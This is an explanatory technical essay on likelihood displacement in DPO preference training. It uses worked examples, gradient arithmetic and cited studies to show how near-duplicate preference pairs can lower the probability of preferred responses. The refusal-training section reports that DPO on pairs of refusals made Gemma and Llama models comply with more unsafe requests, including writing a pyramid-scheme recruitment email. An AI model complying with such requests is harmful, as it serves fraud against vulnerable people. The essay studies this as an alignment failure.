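# How near-duplicate rejected responses in preference pairs push probability toward unintended outputs

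## Preference training and contrastive learning in brief

Preference training is a late stage of language model training. Developers take a prompt and two responses, label one as better, and adjust the model so that the better response (the preferred response) gains probability relative to the worse one (the rejected response). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a popular method, DPO, which needs no separate model to score the responses. When the two responses have very similar wording, training can lower the probability of both, and the probability they lose can go to a third output that nobody wanted.

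Contrastive representation learning trains networks to place related items close together and unrelated items far apart. Researchers in that field have also dealt with comparisons between items that are too similar. This looks much like the problem in preference training, but whether it is the same depends on how each method works.

### How a language model assigns probability to a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A neural network first turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. The model also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding. The inner product of the hidden embedding and a token's unembedding (multiply the entries pairwise, then add)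 is the token's logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of those powers.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", and the hidden embedding after some question were (2, 1). If the tokens' unembeddings were (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), their logits would be 3, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing by the total of 23.8 gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more and vectors with thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

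A response is usually many tokens long. The model computes a new distribution for each token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly with length, so people work with its logarithm. If each token in a 250-token response has a probability of about 0.37, the response has a probability of about e^−250 and a natural log probability of about −250.

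A language model's next-token probabilities sum to one at every step. Each step therefore divides the probability of the text so far among its possible continuations, and the probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt also sum to one (if the model always stops eventually). So if two responses lose probability, the other responses together gain exactly what those two lost.

### Where preference pairs come from

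Before preference training, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to predict, token by token, responses that somebody considers good. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative, the text part of this stage had about 3.7 million examples. Some teams fine-tune on the preferred responses in the preference dataset itself, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue, where no fine-tuned model was available.

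In the simplest way of collecting preference pairs, developers sample two responses to a prompt from the model they are about to train and ask a person which is better. These pairs are on-policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. Off-policy pairs come from another source, such as a different model or an existing dataset. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this distinction from the one between offline and online training, which depends on whether the data stay fixed or new data are added during training. If developers sample pairs from the model once and then train on them for thousands of steps, the data are offline throughout but on-policy only at the start, because training makes the model increasingly different from the version that generated them.

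The labels can come from people or from another AI model. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, has 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses from an unnamed large model, with a label showing which one a human preferred. The Apertus team used an AI judge instead. The larger Apertus model trained first on off-policy pairs, for which the team collected responses from 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters. The judge scored each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the team paired the highest and lowest scorers for each prompt. An on-policy round followed, which paired the best and worst of eight fresh samples per prompt. The smaller model skipped the off-policy round and used twelve samples per prompt in the on-policy one.

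The OLMo 3 project built part of its preference data without a judge. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of its pairs take the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The project's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), justifies this on the grounds that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. However, responses that differ in quality can still have similar text, as when two short refusals get quite different scores but share nearly every word.

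On-policy data seem to work better, at least in some cases. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, found that DPO on pairs a 9-billion-parameter model wrote itself improved results in 10 of 14 settings. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero. The study attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality, though the outside model was also the smaller one.

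### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of an older two-step procedure. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a rater will choose. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood after SFT. A constant called beta (β) sets the size of the penalty.

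Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible model under this scheme has a simple form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by e to the power (reward / β), then rescales everything so that the total is one. Turned around, the formula expresses a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term from the rescaling. That term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from another, and what remains involves only probabilities that the two models can compute. Write p for the probability under the model in training, q for the probability under the reference model, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is then

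loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln( p(y⁺) / q(y⁺) ) − ln( p(y⁻) / q(y⁻) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression in square brackets is the margin between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model. The larger it is, the lower the loss.

For a prompt with short answers, the reference model might give the preferred response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10. Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are initially 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.05, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.5, and the margin becomes ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = ln 3, about 1.10. With β at 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues used, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.110), or 0.640.

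Halving both probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.025, changes the ratios to 0.75 and 0.25. The first is still three times the second, so the loss is still 0.640.

| Model | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| After training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.640 |
| After training, both halved | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.825 | 0.640 |

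In the last row, the preferred response is less likely than it was before training, yet the loss has fallen exactly as much as in the row above. The loss doesn't depend on what the other responses are, so the 0.125 of probability they gained relative to the reference could have gone to a harmless paraphrase or to something much worse.

The reference model was originally meant to keep the trained model from straying, but it cannot stop both probabilities in a pair from falling together, because it contributes only a fixed number for that pair, ln q(y⁺) − ln q(y⁻). Guo, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that adding the same constant to both log-probabilities never changes the loss. They attribute this to the version of the loss used in practice, which covers only the responses in the dataset. A version with a regularizing term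 over all possible responses would determine the absolute levels.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the DPO target as one equation with two unknowns, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. In the paper's example, with β at 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the target is met whenever the preferred response is twenty times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet it, and both have risen from the reference. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0002 also meet it, though both have fallen. (The paper's own second pair, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of five, which is presumably a mistake.) The two probabilities can't add up to more than one, which limits how far they can rise together, but they can keep falling indefinitely.

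The larger β is, the less a pair's margin has to grow before the loss flattens out and the pair has little further effect on training. A margin of ln 3 gives a loss of 0.640 at β = 0.1 and 0.288 at β = 1. Published values of β also depend on whether the loss is length-normalized. The Apertus team report a β of 25 for one DPO run and 0.1 for another, but the first run used a length-normalized loss, which divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. For two responses of 250 tokens each, a β of 25 applied to the per-token average is equivalent to 0.1 applied to the sum.

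The loss is the same for the last two rows of the table, so which one a model ends up in depends on how its parameters respond to each update. The gradient pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, but the preferred response can still become less likely during training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records the log-probabilities of 100 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues while GPT-2 Medium, a small and by now very old model, trained on them. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average for preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The average for rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the margin grew. A thousand passes over 100 examples is far more than anyone would use in practice, but the average for preferred responses had already fallen to −280.5 by epoch 100. Razin and colleagues call this kind of fall likelihood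 displacement.

Preference training can improve a model even though its loss leaves the absolute probabilities of responses open. It raised the smaller *Apertus 1.5* model's average on its developers' benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%, and the larger one's from 55.3% to 61.2%. These gains make it more pressing to know which pairs push probability toward unintended outputs.

### Contrastive representation learning

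In contrastive learning, the network outputs a vector, or embedding, for each item rather than text. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs no human labels. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph in a training batch by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. One copy is the anchor, and the other is the positive, whose embedding should end up close to the anchor's. The negatives, whose embeddings should end up far from the anchor's, are the altered copies of all the other photographs in the batch. A batch of 8,192 photographs therefore supplies 16,382 negatives for each positive pair.

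The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, set up as a multiple-choice problem: given the anchor, pick the one positive out of a line-up in which everything else is a negative. In the form now common, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) restates, it is

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ) ]

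Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive (1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), each sₖ is the similarity between the anchor and one negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is again a softmax, here over the positive and the negatives.

The dog photograph might have a positive with similarity 0.8 and two negatives: a photograph of a different dog, at 0.6, and one of a truck, at 0. With the temperature τ at 0.5, the loss is 0.63 and the other dog receives about 77% of the total push away from the anchor. With τ at 0.1, the loss is 0.13 and the other dog's share is 99.8%. A low temperature puts nearly all the push on the negative most similar to the anchor.

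That pressure can help or harm the embeddings. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) found that the loss works largely because it concentrates somewhat on the most similar negatives. But these negatives are also the most likely to belong with the anchor, as when both show dogs, and pushing them away damages the structure that makes embeddings useful. In the limit where only the nearest negative counts, their networks learned nothing useful. In speech experiments by van den Oord and colleagues, more similar negatives helped. When negatives came only from other recordings, a classifier built on the embeddings identified speech sounds with 57.3% accuracy if the negatives mixed different speakers, and with 64.6% if they all came from the same speaker, which made them harder to tell apart.

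A preference pair can be read the same way, with the rejected response as the negative. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) liken DPO to InfoNCE with one negative, and their results fit the pattern. They produced rejected responses by showing a vision-language model a distorted image, and moderate distortion gave better final models than slight or severe distortion. However, they varied the image, which only indirectly controls how similar the two responses are.

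Lessons about negatives that are too similar may not carry over from embeddings to preference pairs. InfoNCE compares items that all appear in its loss, while DPO compares two responses out of an enormous number of possible responses whose probabilities sum to one, and most of those do not appear in the loss.

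## When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer

Researchers had noticed in several papers that preferred responses were losing probability before anyone looked closely at which outputs gained it. Razin and colleagues defined the phenomenon, and their two experiments provide most of the evidence that it can be harmful. Both experiments are fairly convincing on a close reading, but their appendices qualify the main numbers.

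### What counts as likelihood displacement

The definition compares a model before and after preference training on N pairs. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the preference loss is lower after training and the average log-probability of the preferred responses is lower too:

(1/N) Σ ln p_after(y⁺) < (1/N) Σ ln p_before(y⁺)

The definition can also apply to a single pair. The pair in the last row of the earlier table of DPO losses meets it, because the preferred response's probability fell from 0.20 under the reference model to 0.15 even though the loss fell.

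Long responses can dominate the average log-probability because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the log-probability of a short preferred response rises from −10 to −8 and that of a long one falls from −250 to −260. The average falls by 4, even though the short response becomes about seven times as likely.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Moving probability from "Yes" to "yes" is benign. Telling the two kinds apart requires looking at outputs outside the training pair, and a long response has too many alternatives to list. Both experiments therefore use tasks whose answers are easy to sort into good and bad.

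Displacement may usually do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on maths and reasoning. Razin and colleagues count such results as catastrophic displacement. They argue that only a few responses to a maths problem are correct, so almost any probability the preferred response loses will go to a wrong one. This seems too strong for worked solutions, since a correct solution can be worded in many ways and some of the lost probability could go to those other wordings.

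### One prompt and two one-word answers

In a very small first experiment, Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which asks the model whether it would say a given statement. All the prompts concern the belief that the ends justify the means. One of the statements is "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals".

The researchers used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They first gave each model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on all 1,000 prompts to teach it to answer with a single token. If the statement fitted the trait, the label was a random choice from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". If it didn't, the label came from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". They then picked one prompt at random, chose a preferred and a rejected token, and ran 100 steps of DPO on that example.

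They did ten such runs for each pair of tokens, with different prompts, and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step, which left five to ten runs per pair. Unstable training therefore can't explain the results. Each run used one training example with one-token responses, which also rules out several explanations from earlier papers, such as competition between training examples or overlap between long responses.

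| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Largest fall in preferred token | Gainers with a different meaning | Preferred token, start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | no clear gain |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
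| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none | no clear gain |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

The second row is the paper's best-known example: training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The largest fall in the table, however, was benign. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but nearly all of it went to other spellings of the same answer. By step 100, "yes" with a space in front had gained 0.69 and "yes" without one had gained 0.26. (A model treats these as separate tokens.)

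Tokens with the wrong meaning gained probability only when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, as with "No" and "Never" or "Sure" and "Yes". When "Yes" was preferred over "No", variants of "Yes" gained probability instead. This pattern is the main reason to suspect that similar pairs push probability toward unintended outputs, though it comes from only six combinations of model and tokens.

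The paper measures each fall as the largest drop between any two training steps, averaged over the runs, so it need not be a drop from start to finish. Summaries of this experiment usually leave this out. The last column of the table comes from the appendix, which lists the three tokens that had gained most by steps 5, 25 and 100. In four of the six rows, the preferred token ended well above its starting level. OLMo's "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps, later lost most of that, and finished 0.18 above where it started. Gemma's "No" must have finished at 0.84 or higher on average, so its dip from 0.65 to 0.44 was temporary.

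Those four rows meet the definition of likelihood displacement if one measures from the preferred token's peak probability, because the token lost probability while the loss was still falling, but not if one compares the model before training with the model after 100 steps. Both readings are defensible, but most readers would take "the preferred answer fell from 0.96 to 0.27" to mean that the answer was less likely after training than before.

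Timing also matters in the best-known example, where OLMo first shifted toward the opposite answer and then returned to the right one in a different spelling. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the top three gainers in all eight runs. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. By step 100, that token and its capitalized version had gained a combined 0.84. Llama's shift was even weaker. "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each reached the top three in only one of five runs at step 5, and in none at step 25.

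The early swing may still matter. In ordinary preference training, a model sees each pair once or a few times, so step 5 may be a better guide to practice than step 100. But ordinary training also includes thousands of other pairs, which could strengthen the swing or cancel it.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on base models that had skipped the supervised stage, because an earlier paper had suggested that this stage was the cause. The preferred token's probability still fell at some point in every setting, by between 0.10 and 0.99. In OLMo and Llama, the probability now went only to words close in meaning to the preferred one, but in Gemma, words with the wrong meaning still gained. When Gemma was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" was up by 0.40 after five steps and among the top gainers in seven of ten runs, though it was again gone from the list by step 25. In Llama,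 the probability of "Sure" rose to 0.99, fell to almost nothing as "certain" gained probability, and then recovered to finish 0.99 above its starting point.

A further set of runs replaced DPO with IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so widening the margin past that target has no benefit. With IPO, the preferred token's probability fell by 0.25 or less in five of the six cases. The exception was again OLMo with "No" preferred over "Never", where the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01. "Yes" was up by 0.50 at step 25 in all ten runs, but a variant of "no" had replaced it by step 100. The learning rate was a tenth of the DPO rate because higher rates made training unstable. This lower rate probably explains why the swing took longer.

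### Training a model to refuse

The second experiment is closer to something a developer might do. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests than the majority they already refused. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. After dropping 15 that lacked a suitable human-labelled answer, they trained on 85% of the rest, or about 370 prompts, and kept the others for testing.

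Each model generated its own training data by producing two responses to every prompt. The benchmark's judge, a language model that *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) identifies as a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model called PairRM ranked them. Breaking these ties at random led to similar results, so PairRM's rankings don't seem to matter much.

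Since the models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined to write such an email in one response and declined to help with a pyramid scheme in the other. In both, it then asked in identical words whether it could help with something else. A pair like this has no compliant response for training to make less likely, so training only pushes one refusal away from another.

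The researchers then ran one pass of DPO with β at 0.1, about twelve updates of 32 pairs each. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. During training, the log-probability of the preferred responses dropped by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Llama wrote the pyramid-scheme email when asked for it again. IPO also lowered refusal rates.

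Refusals often drop when developers train for helpfulness and safety at once, because the two goals conflict. In this case, the training used no helpfulness data and aimed only to make the model refuse.

To find out which pairs were responsible, Razin and colleagues trained each model separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, refusal rates dropped, much as they had on the full dataset, and the probability of the preferred responses fell too. The result for two refusals is stronger evidence of catastrophic displacement, because the models became more compliant even though every preferred response was a refusal. With two non-refusals, the preferred response was a compliant answer, so some loss of refusals would be unsurprising even without displacement.

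The results call for some caution because a lower learning rate might have done less damage. The researchers tried five rates and chose the largest for which the loss ended lower than it began, which was 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is fifty times the rate in the Persona experiment and five times the rate in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained with DPO at the same β.

When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar inside the model, refusal rates rose at the same learning rate. But 5% of 370 prompts is about 18 pairs, less than one batch, so this run differed from the original in the number of updates as well as in the data. The preferred responses still lost probability, by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, even though the models became safer. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore not enough to conclude that a model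 has got worse.

### How far the result generalizes

Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement happens everywhere, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models. They tested models from 2024 with at most about eight billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether training on pairs of refusals would weaken a current model in the same way.

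There is more evidence for the milder claim that preferred responses lose probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses can fall in Pythia-410M, a small model, when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that preferred responses also became less likely when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR, a summarization dataset. By the second pass over the data, the DPO model's summaries lost to the original model's more than half the time. Too many passes can harm a model in several ways, so displacement may not be the reason the summaries got worse. These models are also old or small by current standards.

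In some reports of displacement, the preferred response's probability falls from a peak, as in much of the Persona experiment. *ACPO* (2026) trained a model that handles both images and text, and tracked the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to each response. The preferred response's reward rose at first, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to about −25. If the paper computes this reward in the usual way, a value above zero means the preferred response was still more likely than under the reference model.

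A related effect occurs in reinforcement learning. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to a problem, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, and lowers the probability of the rest. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), correct answers often became less likely or only slightly more likely. The paper calls this lazy likelihood displacement, which is defined more loosely than the effect in preference training because it also covers small gains. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search tool. According to its theorem, the effect is worse when correct and incorrect answers are similar and when the incorrect answers have low probability.

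Recent training projects also show that DPO doesn't always undermine safety or ability. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using it to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. The preferred responses were refusals and the rejected ones were the fine-tuned model's usual answers, so a typical pair presumably contrasted refusing with complying. When people wrote the refusals, the model forgot other skills and began to refuse too often, which is the opposite of what happened to Llama and Gemma. Both problems went away once the model wrote the refusals itself, prompted by a special instruction.

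In *Olmo 3*, the 7-billion-parameter model also did better overall after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning when it started from DPO rather than from supervised fine-tuning alone. This fits the view of Razin and colleagues that displacement is often benign when the aim is to follow instructions well, since a request for a recipe or a summary has many acceptable answers.

### Why a likelier preferred response is not always better

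Some developers guard against the decline by adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron both used such a term, according to *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024). *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the term largely suppressed the decline in its own experiments, but did not test whether the decline would appear without it. Projects that use the term therefore provide little evidence of how common displacement would otherwise be.

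Shi and colleagues tested whether models that assign preferred responses a higher probability also give better answers. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and hinge loss. For each loss, they tried six values of its main constant. During training, they measured the probability each model assigned to preferred responses it had not trained on, and used a reward model to compare its answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

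Models that gave preferred responses a middling probability often produced the best answers. A curve fitted the relationship between preferred log-probability and win probability with about 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger. A curve always fits at least as well as a straight line, but this difference is sizeable. Under DPO and IPO, very large margins between preferred and rejected responses went with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. The evidence is limited because the reward model and prompts were private and the test measured general quality rather than safety.

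Models that gave preferred responses a somewhat lower probability produced more diverse text, and the proposed explanation is that this diversity helped them on new prompts. But on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual, trivia-style questions, models that gave preferred responses a higher probability scored better. The best probability therefore depends on the task, and it is probably higher where few answers are correct.

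Shi and colleagues also looked for a sign that the preferred answer's probability had fallen too far. They tracked the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Suppose there are only two tokens and the preferred one starts at a probability of 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As it loses probability to the other token, entropy rises, reaching 1 bit when the two are equal. If the preferred token's probability keeps falling, entropy drops again, returning to 0.47 bits when the preferred token is at 0.1 and the other is at 0.9.

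Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, and the fall often began when answers started to get worse. The lost probability seems to have gone to reasonable alternatives early in training, and later to tokens that people would not choose. Hinge loss also failed, but there entropy kept rising while the ten most likely tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, which made the output more random.

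The supervised term did not solve this problem. When it had little effect on the preferred response's probability, it made little difference to answer quality, and when it did raise that probability, it could raise it too far. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared how accurately models trained with several losses could tell preferred from rejected responses. Accuracy also dropped more with the supervised term than with most of the alternatives. The same was true of DPOP, a version of DPO that penalizes the model if the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

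## Why similar pairs make both probabilities fall

The same parameters produce both responses in a pair, so a change that makes the rejected response less likely also affects the preferred one. If the model represents the two responses very similarly, this effect can outweigh DPO's upward push on the preferred response, so that both probabilities fall. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) named this coupling gradient entanglement and worked out when it moves both probabilities in the same direction.

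### What one update does to each response

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a vector with one entry for every parameter in the model. Each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Write g⁺ for the preferred response's gradient and g⁻ for the rejected one's. For a single pair, one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

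C · ( g⁺ − g⁻ )

where C is the learning rate times β times a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the pair's margin grows.

If the step is small, a log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient and the change in the parameters. (This first-order approximation ignores how the gradients themselves change during the step.) With ⟨a, b⟩ for an inner product and ‖a‖² for a vector's squared length, the two changes are

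change in ln p(y⁺) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

change in ln p(y⁻) ≈ C · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

The squared lengths are the intended effects, one upward and one downward. The inner product is the side effect, and it appears in both lines. When the gradients point in similar directions it is positive, so it pulls the preferred response down and holds the rejected one up. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The margin therefore grows whatever happens to the two probabilities, and there are three possible outcomes:

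- The preferred response gains probability and the rejected one loses it if ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is smaller than both squared lengths.
- Both responses lose probability, the rejected one more, if ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖².
- Both responses gain probability, the preferred one more, if ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is larger than ‖g⁻‖² but smaller than ‖g⁺‖².

Suppose a model has only two parameters, C is 1, and the preferred gradient is (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4. Three different rejected gradients would then give the three outcomes.

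| Rejected gradient | Inner product | Squared length of rejected gradient | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin | Preferred change per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | −2 | 5 | +6 | −7 | +13 | +0.46 |
| (2.1, 0.1) | 4.2 | 4.42 | −0.2 | −0.22 | +0.02 | −10 |
| (1.9, 0.1) | 3.8 | 3.62 | +0.2 | +0.18 | +0.02 | +10 |

The rejected gradients in the second and third rows are nearly the same as the preferred gradient and as each other, yet they move the preferred response's probability in opposite directions because their lengths differ. The rejected gradient is slightly longer than the preferred one in the second row and slightly shorter in the third. If the rejected and preferred gradients had exactly equal lengths, the preferred response's probability could not fall and the rejected response's could not rise, however similar the gradients' directions.

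Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, use this to derive a safe range for the gradient lengths. If the two gradients have a positive cosine similarity ρ, DPO works as intended on a pair only if the rejected gradient is between ρ and 1/ρ times as long as the preferred one. At a similarity of 0.5, it can be half to twice as long, but at 0.99 the two lengths have to match to within about 1%. Similar responses are risky because a very small difference in gradient length is enough to move both probabilities the same way.

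Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which is the condition for both probabilities to fall. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that unlikely tokens have larger gradients. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.95 contributes 0.1, and one at 0.5 contributes 1. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses raises their probability, which should shorten their gradients. Preference training then makes rejected responses less likely, which should lengthen theirs.

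### How near-duplicates amplify movement

For a given step size, the near-duplicates in the table change the probabilities very little. The preferred response changes by 0.2, compared with 6 for the distinct pair. But the change per unit of margin is large. In the second row, the preferred response's log probability falls by 10 for every unit the margin increases. If the gradients stayed the same, a margin of 1 would make the preferred response about 22,000 times less likely.

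The loss does little to stop this. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 lowers the pair's weight only from 0.5 to 0.475, so the pair still affects training almost as strongly as it did at the start. Common optimizers such as Adam and its variants can make the problem worse because they divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If nearly all the pairs in the dataset are near-duplicates, their small gradients can still produce updates of ordinary size.

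Exact duplicates have no effect under DPO because their gradients are equal, so g⁺ − g⁻ is zero. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute displacement to similar responses and give two examples from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. In one, the preferred and rejected responses are both "Female.", so that pair can't have caused any displacement. The other pair could have, because its responses differ. Both report that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, but only the preferred one calls him the protagonist.

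Over a whole training run, preferred responses lose much less than 10 log units per unit of margin. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* trained Pythia-410M on the Anthropic dialogues, preferred responses lost 11.90 log units and rejected ones lost 26.35. The margin grew by 14.45, so preferred responses lost about 0.8 log units per unit of margin. The figure for the GPT-2 Medium run described earlier is about 0.5. Both figures are averages over many kinds of pairs, so they don't rule out much higher losses for near-duplicates.

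Yang and colleagues measured how often real pairs have aligned gradients, using a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback test set. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so some interference between the two responses is normal. For 81.7% of pairs, it was smaller than the squared length of the rejected gradient, so one DPO step would lower the rejected response's probability. For most of the remaining pairs, a step would raise the probability of both responses. How often the preferred response's probability would fall can't be determined from these figures, because it also depends on the length of the preferred gradient. The averages suggest that the typical pair is not a near-duplicate, because the mean inner product was less than a quarter of the mean squared length of the rejected gradient.

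### Why margin-only losses share a direction

DPO's weight affects only the size of the step. The direction, g⁺ − g⁻, depends on the model and the pair. The same is true of every loss that depends on the two log-probabilities only through their margin, including IPO, because the chain rule makes the gradient of any such loss a single number multiplied by g⁺ − g⁻. So at any given point in training, replacing DPO with IPO or changing β changes the length of a step on one pair but not whether it raises or lowers the preferred response's probability, unless IPO has overshot its target, in which case the step reverses.

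In a real network the two gradients change during training, so the update direction changes too. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simpler model in which each response has a fixed list of features and training learns one coefficient per feature. In that model, every update for a pair follows the difference between the two responses' features. Chen and colleagues show that a loss can change the direction by weighting g⁺ and g⁻ differently, as some modified losses do.

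The choice of margin-only loss still matters when there are many pairs, because the total update is a weighted sum and the weights can change its direction. Suppose a prompt has one preferred response and two rejected ones, with the gradients in the first two rows of the table. At equal weights, the distinct pair dominates and the preferred response's probability rises. But the distinct pair's margin grows 650 times as fast, so its weight shrinks while the near-duplicate's hardly changes. If the near-duplicate's weight stays at 0.5, the preferred response's probability starts to fall once the distinct pair's weight drops below 1/60. With β at 0.1, that happens at a margin of about 41. Under IPO, the weight instead shrinks linearly and reaches zero at the target margin, so the preferred response's probability would start to fall at a different point.

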